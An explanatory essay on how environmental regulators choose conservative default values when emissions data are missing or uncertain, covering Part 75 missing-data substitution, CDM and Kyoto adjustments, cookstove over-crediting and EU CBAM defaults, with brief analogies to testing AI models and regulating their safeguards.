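Many coal plants have a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the gas before it leaves the chimney. When the monitor after the scrubber fails, nobody can see directly whether the scrubber is working. If it is not, emissions could be many times higher than usual. The ordinary substitute values would then be far too low, because the percentiles behind them come mostly from hours when the scrubber was running.

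Section 75.34, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, therefore lets a plant use the ladder for a missing hour only if operating records show that its controls were working properly. Without those records, the plant must report the maximum potential concentration, even if its monitor has an excellent record. The only alternative is to report a reading of the untreated gas from a certified monitor placed before the scrubber.

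Suppose the coal plant above installs a scrubber that brings its normal reading down to 50 ppm. Its maximum potential concentration is still 1,000 ppm. If the monitor fails for 30 hours and the plant cannot show that the scrubber worked, it reports 150 tons, twenty times the 7.5 tons it probably emitted.

If the plant can prove that its controls were working, the value it reports depends on availability. At 90% or more, it uses the ordinary ladder. Between 80% and 90%, it can report the highest reading from hours when the scrubber was working. If that was 80 ppm, it reports 12 tons. Below 80%, it reports either the maximum expected concentration, which is a ceiling that assumes working controls, or 1.25 times the highest reading with the scrubber working, whichever is higher. If the maximum expected concentration is 90 ppm, the plant uses 1.25 times 80 ppm, which is 100 ppm, and reports 15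 tons. The EPA added the two options for availability below 90% in 2008. Before then, a plant below 80% had to report the maximum potential value even if it could prove that its controls were working.

The plant needs this proof for every hour of the gap. If the records were missing for two of the 30 hours, those two would add 10 tons, compared with 14 tons for the other 28. The plant's quality assurance plan must list in advance the operating parameters the plant will track during a gap and the ranges that count as proper operation. Each quarter, its representative must certify that the controls worked in every gap where the plant used the lower values.

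A comparable AI developer would not have tested whether its model can help someone build a weapon, but could show that its safeguards against such help were working. Following section 75.34, a regulator could ease the consequences of the missing test without deciding that the model lacks the capability. The comparison is weaker on proof, because a scrubber's operating records show fairly directly whether it is running, whereas evidence that an AI safeguard works comes largely from people trying to break it and is limited by their effort.

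### Do the rules keep monitors running?

The EPA argues that the substitute values give plants a reason to keep gaps in their data few and short, because plants have to surrender allowances for any tons the values overstate.

Monitors at US power plants have few gaps. In an analysis of substitute data published in February, EPA (2021) found that 3,963 combustion units had measured data for 99.4% of about 181 million operating hours between 2015 and 2019. The total appears to count an hour once for each quantity a unit reports, because the units could have run for only about 174 million hours in those five years. The share of hours with substitute values ranged from 0.2% for oxygen to 1.1% for gas flow.

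The EPA also sorted the roughly 1.1 million surrogate hours by how likely the formula was to overstate emissions. The likelihood was low for 35% of them, moderate for 22% and high for 42%. (Under 300 hours fell outside these groups because the EPA reviews such cases individually.)

In a second analysis, published in July, EPA (2021) used the last availability figure reported for each monitor in each year. The medians for 2020 were 99.7% for carbon dioxide, 99.6% for the nitrogen oxides rate, 99.8% for sulphur dioxide and 99.9% for gas flow. The nitrogen oxides figure may be the lowest because it depends on two monitors working at once.

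The typical monitor hardly ever fails, yet 42% of surrogate hours came from the harshest formulas, probably in part because a few bad monitors produce most of the missing hours. A monitor with 75% availability misses 2,190 of the 8,760 hours in a year, about as many as 83 monitors with 99.7% availability, which miss about 26 hours each. New monitors without data and scrubbers without records are also assigned the maximum value immediately, whatever their availability. The EPA's totals do not separate these causes.

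These figures cannot show that the ladder caused the good record, because every plant in the data faced the same rules and there are no similar plants without the ladder to compare them with. The good record could be due to the plants' separate legal duty to run and test their monitors, or to reliable equipment. Medians are also a poor guide to the plants that the harsher bands are meant to influence, and the EPA left outliers off its charts of the range.

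A better test would use the ladder's cut-offs. If the incentive works, plants slightly below 95% should repair their monitors faster than plants slightly above it, because they face the higher value after 8 hours instead of 24. Researchers could also compare years with different allowance prices, since a ladder that works mainly through money should be much less effective when allowances are cheap. In the first 30-hour example, falling from the top band to the bottom adds 78 tons, which would cost $39,000 at $500 a ton and $78 at $1 a ton.

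The closest thing to a before-and-after record comes from RECLAIM, a separate market for nitrogen and sulphur oxides in the Los Angeles area with its own tiered rules for missing data. The *Annual RECLAIM Audit* (2005) from the AQMD, the regional air regulator, gives the share of emissions that facilities calculated with those rules. For nitrogen oxides, the share fell from 23% in 1995 to 4.5% in 2003, and for sulphur oxides it fell from 40% to 4.7%. The decline was uneven, and the sulphur share rose from 13% to 20% between 1998 and 1999.

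This fits the incentive argument, but the regulator gives a different main reason. Most of the facilities that used the rules in 1995 had not certified their monitors in time, so they had no valid history and had to assume that their equipment had run non-stop at full capacity. Technical problems had delayed many certifications, and the regulator set up a working group with the companies to solve them. The share then fell as facilities gained experience. The harsh default may have sped up certification, but it also penalized facilities for measurement problems that they could not always solve alone. The same could easily happen in AI testing, where the methods are still immature.

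RECLAIM also shows how a strict default can penalise late paperwork. The largest sources had to send in a report every day, and a late one could force them to discard good readings and use the missing-data rules instead. Sometimes a report did not arrive because of a communication error the operator had not noticed. The regulator eventually built a website where operators could check what it had received.

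The defaults overstated emissions more for some types of plant than for others. Assuming constant operation was often close to accurate for refineries, which run around the clock, but could give far too high a figure for equipment that runs on and off. Refineries accounted for 51% of the nitrogen oxides and 78% of the sulphur oxides that facilities calculated with the missing-data rules in 2003. The regulator could not say how much of the total was overstatement.

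Part 75 also leaves some room for gaming. A plant can miss 438 of 8,760 hours and stay at 95%, which is enough for 18 gaps of 24 hours at the mild average. An operator with no scrubber could in principle burn dirtier coal while its monitor was off, if the hours on either side looked normal. The EPA's guide also treats a gap that runs past the end of a quarter as two gaps, so 30 missing hours split evenly across midnight on 31 March would count as two short gaps. The EPA did not look for signs of such gaming in either of its analyses.

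The most direct check on the plants' reports is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019). The auditors recalculated the results of more than 234,000 quality tests from 2016 to early 2018 for a random sample of 77 units. In every case, the plant's data supported the reported pass or fail. This is good evidence that plants do not mislabel failed tests, although the plants submitted the test data themselves.

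Site visits were much rarer. Between 2016 and June 2018, the EPA did field audits at 16 of more than 1,000 facilities, and nine of the ten state agencies that the auditors contacted were not doing full field audits. The 16 visits produced 50 recommendations, most of them about out-of-date plans, events missing from maintenance logs or the proper use of the missing-data rules. The EPA had chosen mainly large emitters, so the results may not represent the industry, but nearly all the recommendations dealt with conditions that could be found only by visiting the plant.

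## How carbon offset methods discount uncertain reductions

A power plant with a broken monitor reports high emissions. For a project that sells carbon credits the safe direction reverses, because the developer profits from overstating its reductions. Developers calculate

reduction = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

where leakage is any increase that the project causes elsewhere. To keep the reduction low, a developer needs a low estimate of the baseline and high estimates of the other two.

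The landfill in the first section had a baseline of 5,000 tonnes and emissions of 2,000, so it earned 3,000 credits. If each figure could be wrong by 10%, a cautious developer would enter 4,500 and 2,200 and claim 2,300 credits. The claim falls by 23%, although each input changed by only 10%, because both margins are subtracted from the difference between them. A project that reduces emissions only slightly below its baseline loses a much larger share of its credits. If the landfill still emitted 4,000 tonnes, the same margins would cut its credits from 1,000 to 100.

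Whether a high or low estimate is the safe one can also change within one company's emissions report. The Compliance Forum notes that a plant that subtracts the carbon in its products has to use a low estimate of that carbon. Suppose a chemical plant brings in 10,000 tonnes of carbon a year and ships out 4,000 in its products, so it emits the other 6,000. If both figures are uncertain by 2%, the plant reports emissions of 10,200 − 3,920 = 6,280 tonnes of carbon.

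Whether a number is conservative therefore depends on where it goes in the calculation. The same is true in an AI company's risk assessment, where a cautious regulator would use a high estimate of the model's hazardous capabilities and a low estimate of the effect of the company's safeguards.

### Opposite ends of the same interval

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries, created a market for offsets called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Projects in developing countries earned credits that industrial countries could count towards their limits. The UN's climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, publishes the CDM's calculation methods as "tools".

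A wind farm developer can use the UNFCCC's *Tool to calculate the emission factor for an electricity system* to work out how much carbon dioxide the local grid would have emitted without the wind farm. The calculation needs the net calorific value and emission factor of the fuel that the grid's power plants burn. The developer can take these from fuel suppliers' invoices or from reliable national or regional averages. It can also use Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) default values, but only at the lower limit of their 95% confidence interval.

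A project that burns fuel needs the same two figures to calculate its own emissions. Under the first version of UNFCCC's *Tool to calculate project or leakage CO2 emissions from fossil fuel combustion*, a developer without its own data uses defaults from the same IPCC tables, but at the upper limit.

Suppose the tables give coal a net calorific value of 25 gigajoules per tonne, with limits of 20 and 30, and an emission factor of 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, with limits of 0.090 and 0.100.

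| Where the coal appears | Net calorific value | Emission factor | Carbon dioxide per tonne of coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the baseline, as coal the project avoided | 20 | 0.090 | 1.8 tonnes |
| Best estimate | 25 | 0.095 | 2.4 tonnes |
| In the project, as coal it burned | 30 | 0.100 | 3.0 tonnes |

If a project saved a tonne of coal in one place and burned an extra tonne in another, its net effect would be zero, but its accounts would show an increase of 1.2 tonnes.

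This is stricter than the European Commission's reading of "conservative", under which an estimate must be safe 95% of the time. Each lower limit alone is safe 97.5% of the time, and the calculation uses two. If the errors in the two figures are unrelated, the chance that both true values lie below their lower limits is about one in 1,600.

The margin applies only to the IPCC's defaults. A developer that uses a national average adds no margin, although the average may be wrong for a particular plant. The fuel tool limits the error by checking only for calorific values below the IPCC's range, which would make the project's emissions look small. If a supplier or laboratory reports such a value, the developer has to get an explanation from the laboratory or measure again.

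Governments can also build the margin into their own published figures. In October 2008, India's Central Electricity Authority adjusted the IPCC-based fuel factors in its national grid database for uncertainty to follow the CDM's grid tool, according to the version history in its *User Guide*.

The grid tool also contains a harsher default. A new wind farm may make another power plant unnecessary, and the developer has to estimate what that plant would have emitted. Under a simplified option, if power companies in the region already burn gas, the developer counts the unbuilt plant as a gas-fired one with the best available technology, at 0.326 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Once renewables make up more than 20% of the grid's capacity, the developer counts the unbuilt plant as emitting nothing.

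This assumption does not apply to projects in the least developed countries, small island states and countries with fewer than ten registered projects, because they leave the unbuilt plant out of the calculation. The exemption presumably exists because harsh defaults are most burdensome where data are poorest.

### Flares that nobody measures

Landfill gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate much more than carbon dioxide does. Many projects earn credits by collecting the gas and burning it in a flare, but some methane always escapes unburned. UNFCCC's *Project emissions from flaring*, in the version that took effect in March 2019, sets the share of methane that a developer may count as destroyed in each minute.

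| Evidence for that minute | Share counted as destroyed |
|---|---|
| No flame detected | 0% |
| Open flare, flame detected | 50% |
| Low enclosed flare, flame detected, temperature and gas flow within the manufacturer's limits | 80% |
| Taller enclosed flare, same evidence | 90% |
| Enclosed flare, same evidence, plus at least two efficiency tests a year | Average test result minus 5 percentage points |
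| Enclosed flare, same evidence, plus efficiency measured every minute | The measured share |

Suppose a landfill sends 100 tonnes of methane a year to a tall enclosed flare that destroys 98% of it. The developer reports methane emissions of 10 tonnes if it uses the default, 7 if it tests the flare twice a year, and 2 if it measures continuously. The developer can also choose in advance to use the default whenever its efficiency measurements are missing.

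A developer with no monitoring can't use the default. If the flame detector fails for a tenth of the year, the methane sent to the flare during that time counts as released, even if the flare was burning normally. A developer using the default would then report 19 tonnes released instead of 10. American power plants with scrubbers face a similar rule. In both cases the regulator gives partial credit for indirect evidence that a control was running, and no credit when that evidence is missing.

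The 90% default for an enclosed flare is conservative only if the flare destroys at least 90% of its methane. The tool lets owners choose whether to measure, so the owner of a flare that destroys 80% gets credit for more reductions by using the default. Owners of open flares must all use 50%.

### How Kyoto reviewers corrected whole countries

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each industrial country submitted a yearly inventory of its emissions, and a team of international experts reviewed it. The UNFCCC's Decision 20/CMP.1 governed what the team did when an estimate was missing or the country had not followed the IPCC's methods.

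The reviewers sent the country a list of faults within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and the country had six weeks to comment or send a better estimate. If the problem remained, the reviewers replaced the figure themselves, and the country could take a disagreement to the treaty's Compliance Committee.

Reviewers normally began with the IPCC's simplest method and its default factors. If they lacked the data for that, they could extend the trend from earlier years or use something that moves with emissions, such as population. They could also use a related gas or source, or an average from similar countries. They replaced only the faulty part of a calculation where possible and then applied

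adjusted estimate = M × CF

where M is the replacement figure and CF is the conservativeness factor, which depends on how uncertain that kind of figure usually is.

A country's emissions limit was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, so a high base-year figure let it emit more. Reviewers therefore adjusted base-year emissions down and adjusted emissions up for the commitment period, the years when the limit applied. They did the opposite for carbon dioxide that forests remove from the air.

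| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for a claimed reduction | 1,000 tonnes claimed becomes | Factor for later emissions | 1,000 tonnes emitted becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 980 | 1.02 | 1,020 |
| Over 10% to 30% | 0.94 | 940 | 1.06 | 1,060 |
| Over 30% to 50% | 0.89 | 890 | 1.12 | 1,120 |
| Over 50% to 100% | 0.82 | 820 | 1.21 | 1,210 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 730 | 1.37 | 1,370 |

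Suppose a country reports that newly planted forests removed carbon dioxide in one year of the commitment period, but calculated the amount with an unacceptable method. The reviewers' best estimate is 1,000 tonnes. The decision puts estimates of carbon in above-ground growth in the most uncertain band, which has a factor of 0.73, so the country can count 730 tonnes. If only the area of the forests was missing and the rest of the calculation was sound, the reviewers would replace only the area. The factor for area is 0.94, so the country could count 940 tonnes.

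The same lapse could therefore lead to very different penalties. When reviewers replaced an estimate for the commitment period, they added 6% for carbon dioxide from power stations but 37% for nitrous oxide from farm soils, which is much harder to estimate. The penalty was largest for a country that lacked a valid soil estimate for both the base year and a year in the commitment period. If the best estimate was 1,000 tonnes for each year, reviewers would enter 730 tonnes for the base year and 1,370 for the later one, an increase of 88% even though the best estimate had not changed.

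The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the uncertainty range, so the adjusted figure should be conservative about three times out of four. The rules for EU operators are stricter. An operator that replaces a lost laboratory value with a published default that has 20% uncertainty adds the full 20%, while a Kyoto reviewer would add 6%.

The milder margin is easier to defend for countries than it would be for companies, because reviewers chose the estimate under Kyoto, whereas an EU operator can choose the estimate that suits it.

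Reviewers could not make an adjustment that left a country better off than its own figure did. They could depart from the standard factor if they thought it too weak or too harsh for a country, but had to justify this in writing. A country could replace an adjusted commitment-period figure by submitting an acceptable estimate, no later than with its inventory for 2012. A base-year adjustment became permanent once the country's limit had been fixed, and the country could then no longer prove the presumption wrong for that year.

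### What the Paris Agreement's market requires

The Paris Agreement set up a successor to the CDM, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism (also called the Article 6.4 mechanism). Its Supervisory Body adopted a standard for baselines in May 2025. The announcement, published in Scoop as *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, describes an initial "downward adjustment" that sets the baseline below expected emissions, for example by 10%. After that, the adjustment must grow by at least 1% a year. The 1% is a share of baseline emissions in the year the first crediting period starts, according to the text quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025).

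If the landfill with a baseline of 5,000 tonnes had to start 10% lower, its baseline would be 4,500 tonnes in the first year. If the 1% applied to the original 5,000 tonnes, the baseline would then fall by at least 50 tonnes a year, to at most 4,050 in the tenth year. With emissions steady at 2,000 tonnes a year, the project would earn 2,500 credits in the first year and at most 2,050 in the tenth, instead of 3,000 each year.

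The downward adjustment differs from a safety margin because it applies even when the baseline estimate is perfect. The mechanism is meant to bring emissions down over time as well as count them correctly. UNFCCC's standard *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* deals with the adjustment separately from the "conservative business-as-usual baseline", which guards against a wrong estimate of what would have happened without the project. The standard also has a further step for comparing and selecting between baselines.

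A fixed cut also protects against overcrediting, but a developer with excellent data loses the same percentage as one with poor data, so the cut gives neither a reason to measure better. The cut may be much too small as well, since taking off 10% does little to correct for a baseline that is twice as high as it should be.

In its comments on the draft, *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch asked for a tighter rule on benchmarks based on the best available technology. Developers would have had to revise these benchmarks at least every five years, because technology changes quickly. The mechanism's expert panel has since prepared UNFCCC's draft of version 2.0 of the baseline standard, so the details may change. Gold Standard, a private body that certifies offset projects, has adopted baselines below business as usual and the downward adjustment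 in its own *Requirements for baseline determination in methodologies*.

The CDM's defaults are moving into the new mechanism mostly unchanged. A later UNFCCC draft of the flaring tool keeps the 50% and 90% figures and the deductions of 10 and 5 percentage points. Its main change is guidance on working out the uncertainty in default and measured values. An earlier draft was open for public comment for three weeks in September 2025 and received no comments. The expert panel then recommended that the Supervisory Body adopt the tool. By April 2026 the panel was also working on the fuel tool, according to UNFCCC's *Revision CDM tool* (2026).

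### The cookstove defaults

Around 2.4 billion people cook with kerosene or smoky solid fuels such as wood and charcoal. Offset projects give some of them more efficient stoves and earn credits for the fuel they save. In a simplified form, the calculation is

credits = stoves in use × (emissions from the old stove − emissions from the new stove)

with a deduction if people keep using the old stove and often another for leakage. Developers rarely measure all of these quantities, so they fill in many of them with defaults, published figures and surveys.

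Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, checked the results for 51 projects in 25 countries. These projects accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the five methods they studied. They chose the largest projects in the 15 countries with the most credits and added small and medium-sized ones at random. For each project, they replaced doubtful inputs with values from published field studies, then recalculated the credits many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges.

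The projects had received 26.7 million credits, 9.2 times the roughly 2.9 million that the recalculation supported (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). Gill-Wiehl and colleagues also estimated how much overcrediting each input would have caused if it alone had been wrong. A factor of 1.0 means that the input had no effect, and a factor below 1.0 means that it led to too few credits.

| Input | Overcrediting factor |
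|---|---|
| Share of wood that does not grow back | 1.7 |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | 1.5 |
| Fuel used before and after the new stove | 1.4 |
| Share of distributed stoves in use | 1.4 |
| Share of meals cooked on the new stove | 1.4 |
| Continued use of the old stove | 1.1 |
| Extra cooking because fuel goes further | 1.0 |
| Emissions per tonne of fuel | 0.6 |

No single error comes close to a factor of 9.2, but the errors compound because the inputs are multiplied together. Three inputs that are each 1.5 times too high would make the result 3.4 times too high. A safety margin on one or two inputs, like those the CDM's fuel tools require, would not have fixed the combined error.

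The largest factor is the share of wood that is non-renewable, meaning it does not grow back. If villagers burn a tree and another grows in its place, the new tree takes the carbon dioxide back out of the air, so saving that wood does not earn a credit. If a project saves wood that would have released 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it earns 900 credits when 90% of the wood is non-renewable and 300 when 30% is.

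All the methods once relied on CDM default values for this share, which Gill-Wiehl and colleagues judged inaccurate. After those defaults expired, developers could calculate their own share with another CDM tool or accept a new default of 30%, but they rarely chose the new default. Across the sample, developers used shares that were on average three times as high as the best published estimates, and in one case 16 times as high. Researchers had published such estimates for eight years, yet every project used a higher figure from the tool or the old defaults.

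The 30% figure failed because it was optional. A conservative default works only if claimants cannot replace it with a more favorable number with no better support.

Other defaults also favoured the developer. The CDM's default efficiency for an open wood fire, the share of the wood's heat that reaches the pot, was 10% until its methodology panel raised it to 15% in 2022. For a new stove that is 30% efficient, this lowers the calculated wood saving from 1 − 10/30 = 67% to 1 − 15/30 = 50%. In the same year the panel cut the default for charcoal from six tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal to four. The sample predates these revisions, and every project in it that used the charcoal conversion used a figure of at least 4.8 tonnes.

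Surveys overstated how much people used the stoves. Projects reported that 86% of their stoves were in use and that households using them cooked 98% of their meals on them. Independent field studies suggest 58% and 52%. Multiplying each pair of rates, the stoves cooked about 84% of the meals they could have by the projects' figures, and about 30% by the field studies' figures.

One CDM method let surveyors measure use by asking whether a household had used its new stove in the last week or month. A yes counted as full use for the next one or two years, with a discount if the household said it had also used its old stove. Many people would say yes to be polite, especially when the surveyor works for the company that supplied the stove.

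One input to the CDM's cookstove methods was wrong in the conservative direction. Under an early agreement, the CDM could not give credits for reduced deforestation, so these methods calculated baseline emissions as if households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. Burning fossil fuels emits less than burning wood, so this assumption alone would have given projects too few credits, but the other errors were large enough that projects received too many overall. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues' overall result is more credible because they counted an error that worked against it.

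The exact factor of 9.2 is less certain than the direction of the finding. It relies on field results from similar projects, and those results vary widely. For instance, the share of meals cooked on a new stove ranged from 16% to 85%. The sample was also not random. Estimates for individual methods have very wide intervals. The worst method, a CDM method for wood stoves, has a central estimate of 23.5 and an interval of 0 to 49.

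Still, the pattern across methods is consistent with weak measurement causing the over-crediting. Projects that metered fuel or tracked its sales for every household received only 1.5 times as many credits as they should have. That estimate comes from three projects, all using wood pellets, and its interval of 0.6 to 2.4 includes 1, which would mean accurate crediting.

In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, Roth, Masera and colleagues replied on behalf of the Cleaner Cooking Coalition, which campaigns for access to sustainable cooking. They welcomed the examination of stove offsets and accepted the criticism, but opposed excluding the poorest households as part of the remedy. One of them is a director of Hestian, and another runs an environmental technology company.

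Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the market to fund only stoves that the World Health Organization considers clean, such as electric, gas and ethanol ones, though they acknowledge that users may struggle to keep buying the fuel. Someone could reject the proposal because poor families might not be able to afford the fuel and still want developers to count the tonnes correctly, so this objection does not weaken the case for better defaults.

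Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recommend a ranking, much like the EU's tracks, of the evidence for how much people use their stoves. Meters or fuel purchase records come first, followed by tests in which staff weigh a household's fuel over several days, then repeated surveys, and finally conservative values from published studies. The last option costs nothing, so a small project could still take part. But a project that has meter readings or purchase records would have to use them. Some projects in the sample had collected purchase data but left it out of their calculations.

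## How the EU border levy sets default values for importers without data

EU importers can often choose between measured data and a default value, much as cookstove developers could. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers of aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, iron and steel for the greenhouse gases that foreign producers released in making them. It is meant to prevent carbon leakage, which happens when companies move production to countries with weaker climate policies or when dirtier imports replace EU goods.

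The levy applies to goods imported since January 2026, after a trial period that began in October 2023. The importer must surrender a certificate for each tonne of emissions, and the certificate's price follows that of EU allowances. The first declarations, covering 2026, are due by 30 September 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), amended in October 2025, lets importers of goods other than electricity report either the actual emissions of the factory that made the goods or a default value. An accredited verifier must confirm actual figures but not default values, and importers can use the defaults without showing that they lacked better data.

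### From a country average to a default value

The default value for each product is the exporting country's average emissions per tonne plus a mark-up, the levy's term for a safety margin. The European Commission published these values in Implementing Regulation 2025/2621, which applies from January 2026. It gave its reasons in the preamble, which appears in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025) on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The Commission draws on data from its Joint Research Centre and on reports from the trial period. If it considers neither reliable, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne, among those with reliable data.

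This fallback is harsh for most countries but not all. Suppose the ten countries emit between 3.0 and 4.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of a product and average 3.4. A country that emits 2.0 has a strong reason to supply reliable data, but one that emits 3.8 is better off supplying none, because its exporters' customers then pay for 3.4.

For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, according to S&P Global, while fertilisers carry only 1%. These percentages understate the effect on the bill. A worked example for Egyptian urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, comes from Sandbag's *CBAM Fertiliser inflation* (2026), a brief by a climate think tank. The default is 1.404 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of urea. EU fertiliser plants still get free allowances, so the importer gets a matching deduction, which is 97.5% of a benchmark of 0.902 tonnes. At €80 a certificate,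 the charge is

(1.404 − 0.975 × 0.902) × 80 = €41.96 per tonne of urea.

If the default were 10% higher, the charge would be €53.20, or 27% more, because the deduction would stay the same. A default 30% higher would raise the charge by 80%. The effect will fade as the EU withdraws free allowances and the deduction shrinks.

Some of the figures already contain a margin before the mark-up is added. *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, from the European metal distributors' federation EUROMETAL, describes how the Commission revised its first draft. If the trial period had produced more than 30 data points for a product from one country, the Commission considered the 90th percentile of those values. It adopted that figure as the default if it was higher than the Joint Research Centre's original and the country's share of imports exceeded 3%. Using the 90th percentile is hard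 to reconcile with the regulation, which calls for a country's average plus a mark-up. The procedure could also only raise a default, although S&P Global reported that some other values fell in the final draft.

The Commission also made mistakes while merging the tables in time for January, and corrected them retroactively in July 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) explains why. For seven countries and territories, including Albania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, the tables had left out the values for certain products. Importers of those products had to use the figure for "other countries", which was at least as high as the missing one. The rule therefore charged importers for the Commission's omission as if the exporting country had no reliable data.

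### Why an average fails when importers can choose

Suppose a country has four steel plants that export equal amounts to the EU and emit 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. One tonne of steel from each plant produces 8.0 tonnes of emissions in total, an average of 2.0. If the Commission sets the default at 2.0, importers will report actual emissions for the two cleaner plants and use the default for the two dirtier ones. The reported total will be 1.6 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.4 tonnes, which is 7.5% too low even though the default equals the true average.

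| Mark-up | Default | Plants that gain from the default | Total reported if importers can choose | Total reported if no plant can get verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.2 and 2.4 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 2.4 | None | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | None | 8.0 | 10.4 |

With a 20% mark-up, the default equals the dirtiest plant's emissions, so nobody can lower the total by using it. The mark-up also gives dirty plants a reason to cut emissions. If the default is 2.0, a plant that goes from 2.4 to 2.2 saves its customers nothing, because they would use the default either way. If the default is 2.6, the plant can have its emissions verified, and every further cut then lowers its customers' bill.

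A regulator that knew every plant's emissions would not need a mark-up. Once the two cleaner plants had reported, it could reset the default to the average of the other two, 2.3. The plant emitting 2.2 would then report, and the default for the last plant would become its actual emissions, 2.4. The Commission does not know the emissions of plants that do not report, so it has to add a mark-up. A regulator of AI might have to do the same if developers could choose whether to test.

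To set the mark-up, the Commission needed to know how far a dirty plant abroad typically lies above its country's average. It did not think it could check the quality of foreign plant data well enough, so it used the deviation of EU plants from the EU average as a proxy. This is reasonable if plants elsewhere differ from one another about as much as European ones do. If they differ more, the mark-up is too small. Suppose the four plants emitted 1.2, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.8 tonnes. Their average would still be 2.0, so a 30% mark-up would give a default of 2.6. The dirtiest plant would use that default, and the reported total would be 7.8 instead of the true 8.0.

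According to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values*, the Commission has also described the mark-ups as compensation for problems in calculating the defaults themselves. Data on European plants can help account for a wide spread around a correct country average, but not for an error in the average itself.

The selection problem returns when importers can use a regional figure instead of the national default, which they may do if they have reliable data showing that the region is cleaner. Suppose half of a country's exports come from a region that emits 1.7 tonnes per tonne of product and half from one that emits 2.3. Before any mark-up, importers from the cleaner region would claim 1.7, and the others would keep the national default of 2.0. The average claimed value would fall to 1.85 unless the Commission raised the default for the dirtier region.

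### Why the mark-up started low

The Commission phased in the mark-up to avoid a sudden jump in prices and to give companies time to adapt. It also expected too few verifiers in the first years, especially 2026. If no plant can get verified, importers cannot choose the lower of the verified and default figures, so a default set at the plain average gives the right total and any mark-up overcharges (last column of the table). A 10% mark-up is a compromise that leaves the total 2.5% too low if every importer can choose and 10% too high if none can.

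There was a shortage of verifiers. They could not register for the levy until September 2026, and the European Commission (2026) published its guidance for them on 24 August. In late November, CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, announced that it had just won accreditation (Haas, 2026, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*). The German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) point out that verifiers must check all of the 2026 data between January and September 2027. A steel distributors' association told S&P Global in January 2026 that a small number of certifiers would face thousands of installations.

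The 20% mark-up applies to goods imported in 2027, but importers don't declare those goods until 2028, so verifiers have an extra year to prepare. Importers still have to set prices now, without knowing whether their suppliers will be verified in time.

The 1% mark-up for fertilisers is harder to explain, because the preamble refers only to "specific considerations" in that sector. Irish Farmers Journal's *Brussels suspends tariffs on some fertilisers to offset CBAM costs* (2026) reported that importers were using defaults because real figures for the plants were unavailable, and that the levy would add an estimated €44 to €58 to a tonne of urea in its first year. While importers can't choose between real figures and defaults, an average plus 1% is about right. Once fertiliser plants can get verified, the 1% will barely affect the selection problem. In the example with four plants, it raises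 the reported total from 7.4 to 7.44. Either fertiliser plants within a country differ very little, or the Commission has accepted some understated emissions to keep farmers' costs down.

The number of importers relying on defaults will become clear only after the first declarations arrive in September 2027. Importers that use default emissions also cannot deduct the carbon price a producer actually paid abroad, as they could if they reported actual emissions. They can deduct only a default carbon price, which the Commission may publish for each country from 2027. A conservative default carbon price is a low one, because it reduces the deduction.

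### Inputs of unknown origin

Many imported goods contain materials from a third country. A Turkish pipe maker may buy its steel from several places, and the importer has to count the emissions from making that steel as well as those from the pipe factory. The importer can combine actual figures for the factory with a default for the steel. According to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*, an importer that uses a default for an input cannot enter actual figures for the materials that went into that input. The default already covers those materials, and the rule keeps importers from replacing only the parts of a default that look too high.

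If the importer cannot identify the country that produced an input, it must use the default of the country with the highest emissions for that input, plus the mark-up. Suppose the defaults per tonne of steel are 1.5 tonnes of emissions for country A, 3.0 for country B and 3.5 for country C. If steel of unknown origin got the average of the three, 2.67, a factory that bought from B could hide the origin and declare a third of a tonne less emissions per tonne of steel, saving about €27 at €80 a certificate. Under the actual rule, hiding the origin would raise the figure to 3.5 and cost the factory €40 more per tonne of steel. A factory that bought from C would pay the same whether or not it disclosed the origin.

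The Commission uses the single highest value when the origin of steel is unknown, and a ten-country average for countries without reliable data. This is plausibly because a company can easily claim not to know where it bought its steel, while a country finds it harder to conceal its emissions, since importers' reports may reveal them. The highest value also applies to companies that honestly do not know, such as a small factory that buys mixed stock from a trader.

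Defaults that vary by country also let a company lower its charge by rearranging its supply chain to pass through a country with a low default. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would treat this as circumvention if the company did it artificially. Artificial changes are hard to distinguish from the switch to cleaner suppliers that the levy is supposed to encourage, because a buyer that uses a default can switch to a dirty plant in a clean country and still pay the lower charge. When there is a high risk that companies are abusing actual emissions figures, the proposal also lets the Commission demand extra evidence, including proof of where and when a factory made the goods. Otherwise, a producer could credit steel from its dirty plant to its clean one.

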